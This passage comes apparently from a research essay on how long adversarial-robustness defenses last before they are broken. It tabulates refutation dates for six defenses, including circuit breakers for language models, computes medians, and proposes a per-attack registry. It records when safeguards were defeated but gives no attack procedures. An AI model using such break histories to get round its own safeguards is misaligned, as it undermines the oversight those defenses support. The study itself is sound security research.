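The next table applies these choices to six defenses. Each start date is the month of the first public version, and each end date is the month when the attack became public. The intervals in brackets are differences between calendar months, so they can be off by almost a month. For example, the 97 days for thermometer encoding become 4 months. A dash means that no known attack from outside the claim came before the refutation.

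| Defense and start date | First attack outside the claim | First refutation of the claim | First complete break | Still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation, November 2015 | – | July 2016 (8) | July 2016 (8) | No useful protection |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, June 2017 | October 2017 (4) | May 2018 (11) | None by May 2022 (more than 59) | 88.00% on MNIST |
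| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, October 2017 | – | February 2018 (4) | February 2018 (4) | 30%, less than without the encoding |
| Defense-GAN, October 2017 | – | February 2018 (4) | July 2019 (21) | 3% |
| Honeypot defense, first version, April 2019 | – | September 2020 (17) | September 2020 (17) | Nothing |
| Circuit breakers, June 2024 | – | July 2024 (1) | October 2025 (16) | Nothing, if one trusts the judge |

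Some of these entries depend on a judgment. Thermometer encoding counts as completely broken only in comparison with adversarial training alone, since 30% accuracy is far from zero. For circuit breakers, the complete break is the one that used ordinary text, and counting the July 2024 attack on embeddings instead would make the date 15 months earlier. The honeypot row covers only the first version. Bryniarski and colleagues broke the amended version, which selects neurons at random, in June 2021, 7 months after CCS published it and 26 months after the first preprint.

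A weaker criterion counts a defense as broken once somebody beats it under any conditions, whether by a refutation or by an attack from outside the claim. Every refutation and every complete break within the claim meets this criterion, so the ordering rule applies to each row and therefore to the medians.

| Criterion | Months, in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Success under any conditions | 1, 4, 4, 4, 8, 17 | 4 |
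| Refutation of the claim | 1, 4, 4, 8, 11, 17 | 6 |
| Complete break | 4, 8, 16, 17, 21, none yet | 16.5 |

The median of six intervals is halfway between the third and the fourth. It can be calculated even though the defense by Mądry and colleagues has no complete break, because that defense had already outlasted the other five. The average can't be calculated without a date for every break. Leaving the unbroken defense out gives an average of 13.2 months, which makes defenses look shorter-lived than they are. Counting it at the 59 months it had already survived gives 20.8, which is still too low.

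The definition affects the median for complete breaks more than it affects the other two medians. The median for complete breaks falls to 12.5 months if the embedding attack on circuit breakers counts. It rises to 19 months if a complete break must leave accuracy at 10% or less, because thermometer encoding then counts as unbroken. The median for refutations stays at 6 months if one uses the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for Mądry and colleagues, or if one ignores such small losses and counts their claim as never refuted.

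Changing the start date has a larger effect than any of this. If we measure from the month of the conference at which each defense appeared, the intervals to refutation are −5, −2, −2, −2, 1 and 2 months, with a median of −2. Four of the six claims had therefore been refuted before the conference took place. The change of start date alone moves the median by eight months.

Six hand-picked cases illustrate these effects but can't be used to estimate how long a typical defense lasts. All six are well known, partly because of how they broke, and well-known defenses attract attackers. A random sample would include many defenses that nobody has ever tried to break.

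### What existing registries record

Two public registries hold some of the information that such estimates would need. RobustML, which Athalye and colleagues recommended in their talk as a way to track progress, lists each defense with its venue, dataset, threat model, clean accuracy and claim, along with any independent analyses. It accepts only defenses and analyses with public code, and keeps preprints on a separate page. It doesn't record when a defense appeared or when someone attacked it, and it has no threshold for calling a defense broken.

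RobustML's entries still help to sort attacks by whether they fall within a defense's claim. For stochastic activation pruning, the registered claim is 51% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, about 0.0157. The summary in Athalye and colleagues' study of ICLR 2018 defenses lists 0% accuracy at 0.031, almost twice that budget, so this best-known figure falls outside the registered claim. But the same paper also reports 9% at 0.015, which falls inside it, so the date of the refutation doesn't change. If the two results had come from different papers a year apart, a record that kept only the 0% would have the wrong date.

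A single entry per defense is not always enough. For PixelDefend at 8/255, the registry lists a claim of 70%, while Athalye and colleagues cite 46% for the version with an ordinary classifier. An attack that left 50% accuracy would refute the 70% claim but not the 46% one. The registry also labels every defense on its list as white-box. The authors could dispute that label for the pixel deflection method and the denoiser from CVPR 2018, because their papers had mostly tested attackers who took no account of the defense.

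RobustBench records the lowest known robust accuracy for each model, which is close to what T(c) requires. A copy of its table in *Initial Query*, a test prompt on Carlini's website, lists each model's venue, and sometimes a month, but not the date of the attack. If the maintainers saved the date each time a figure fell, readers could look up the interval for any threshold, as they can for the MNIST contest. The benchmark would still miss many of the defenses with the most interesting histories. According to its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, it accepts only defenses with generally non-zero gradients, and thermometer encoding doesn't qualify.

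No published study seems to have measured these intervals across many defenses. Attack papers usually report how many defenses they broke. AutoAdvExBench has a fixed threshold, but it measures how many old defenses a language model can break today, not when people first broke them. Intervals appear mostly in isolated remarks with no stated criterion, such as the three years that BaRT is said to have lasted.

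### A record for each attack

A useful registry would have one record for each attack on each claim. Here are example records for the second attack on Defense-GAN and the first attack on the honeypot defense.

| Field | Defense-GAN | Honeypot defense |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The settings of the 2018 attack, and the original ones | The version before the amendment, from code its authors shared |
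| Claim | 96% accuracy on MNIST | AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks |
| Criterion met | Below the claim, and below 10% accuracy | Below the claim, and worse than guessing |
| Attacker's access | White-box | White-box, with and without the signature |
| Budget | ℓ2 of 0.0051, divided by the number of pixels | ℓ∞ of 8/255 |
| Remaining robustness | 3%, or 5% with the original settings | AUC of 0.02 with the signature |
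| Defense first public | October 2017 | April 2019 |
| Attack first public | July 2019 | September 2020 |
| Authors' reply | None known | Accepted the break and amended the defense |

These fields let readers apply their own criterion. Someone who cares only about attackers without the signature can check whether the honeypot attack still counts, and someone who doubts the settings used for Defense-GAN can use the 5% figure. Readers can also use the budget field to compare attacks. Jalal and colleagues say they capped the changes in their attack at the average reported for the 2018 attack. That limit was, if anything, stricter, so larger changes can't explain their attack's success.

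The registry should keep old records when someone corrects a figure. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, for example, Athalye and colleagues reported 20% in the first version of their paper and 30% in the final one. Under a threshold of 25%, the first figure means the defense was broken in February 2018, and the second means it has not been broken. Keeping both records lets a reader who finds the two verdicts in different places see that they come from the same attack.

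It should also record serious attacks that failed. "None yet" can mean that skilled people spent years attacking a defense, as they did with the MNIST network, or that nobody has looked at the code. The amended honeypot defense had no known break between its publication in November 2020 and June 2021, but Carlini had not tested it, so those months were not evidence that it worked.
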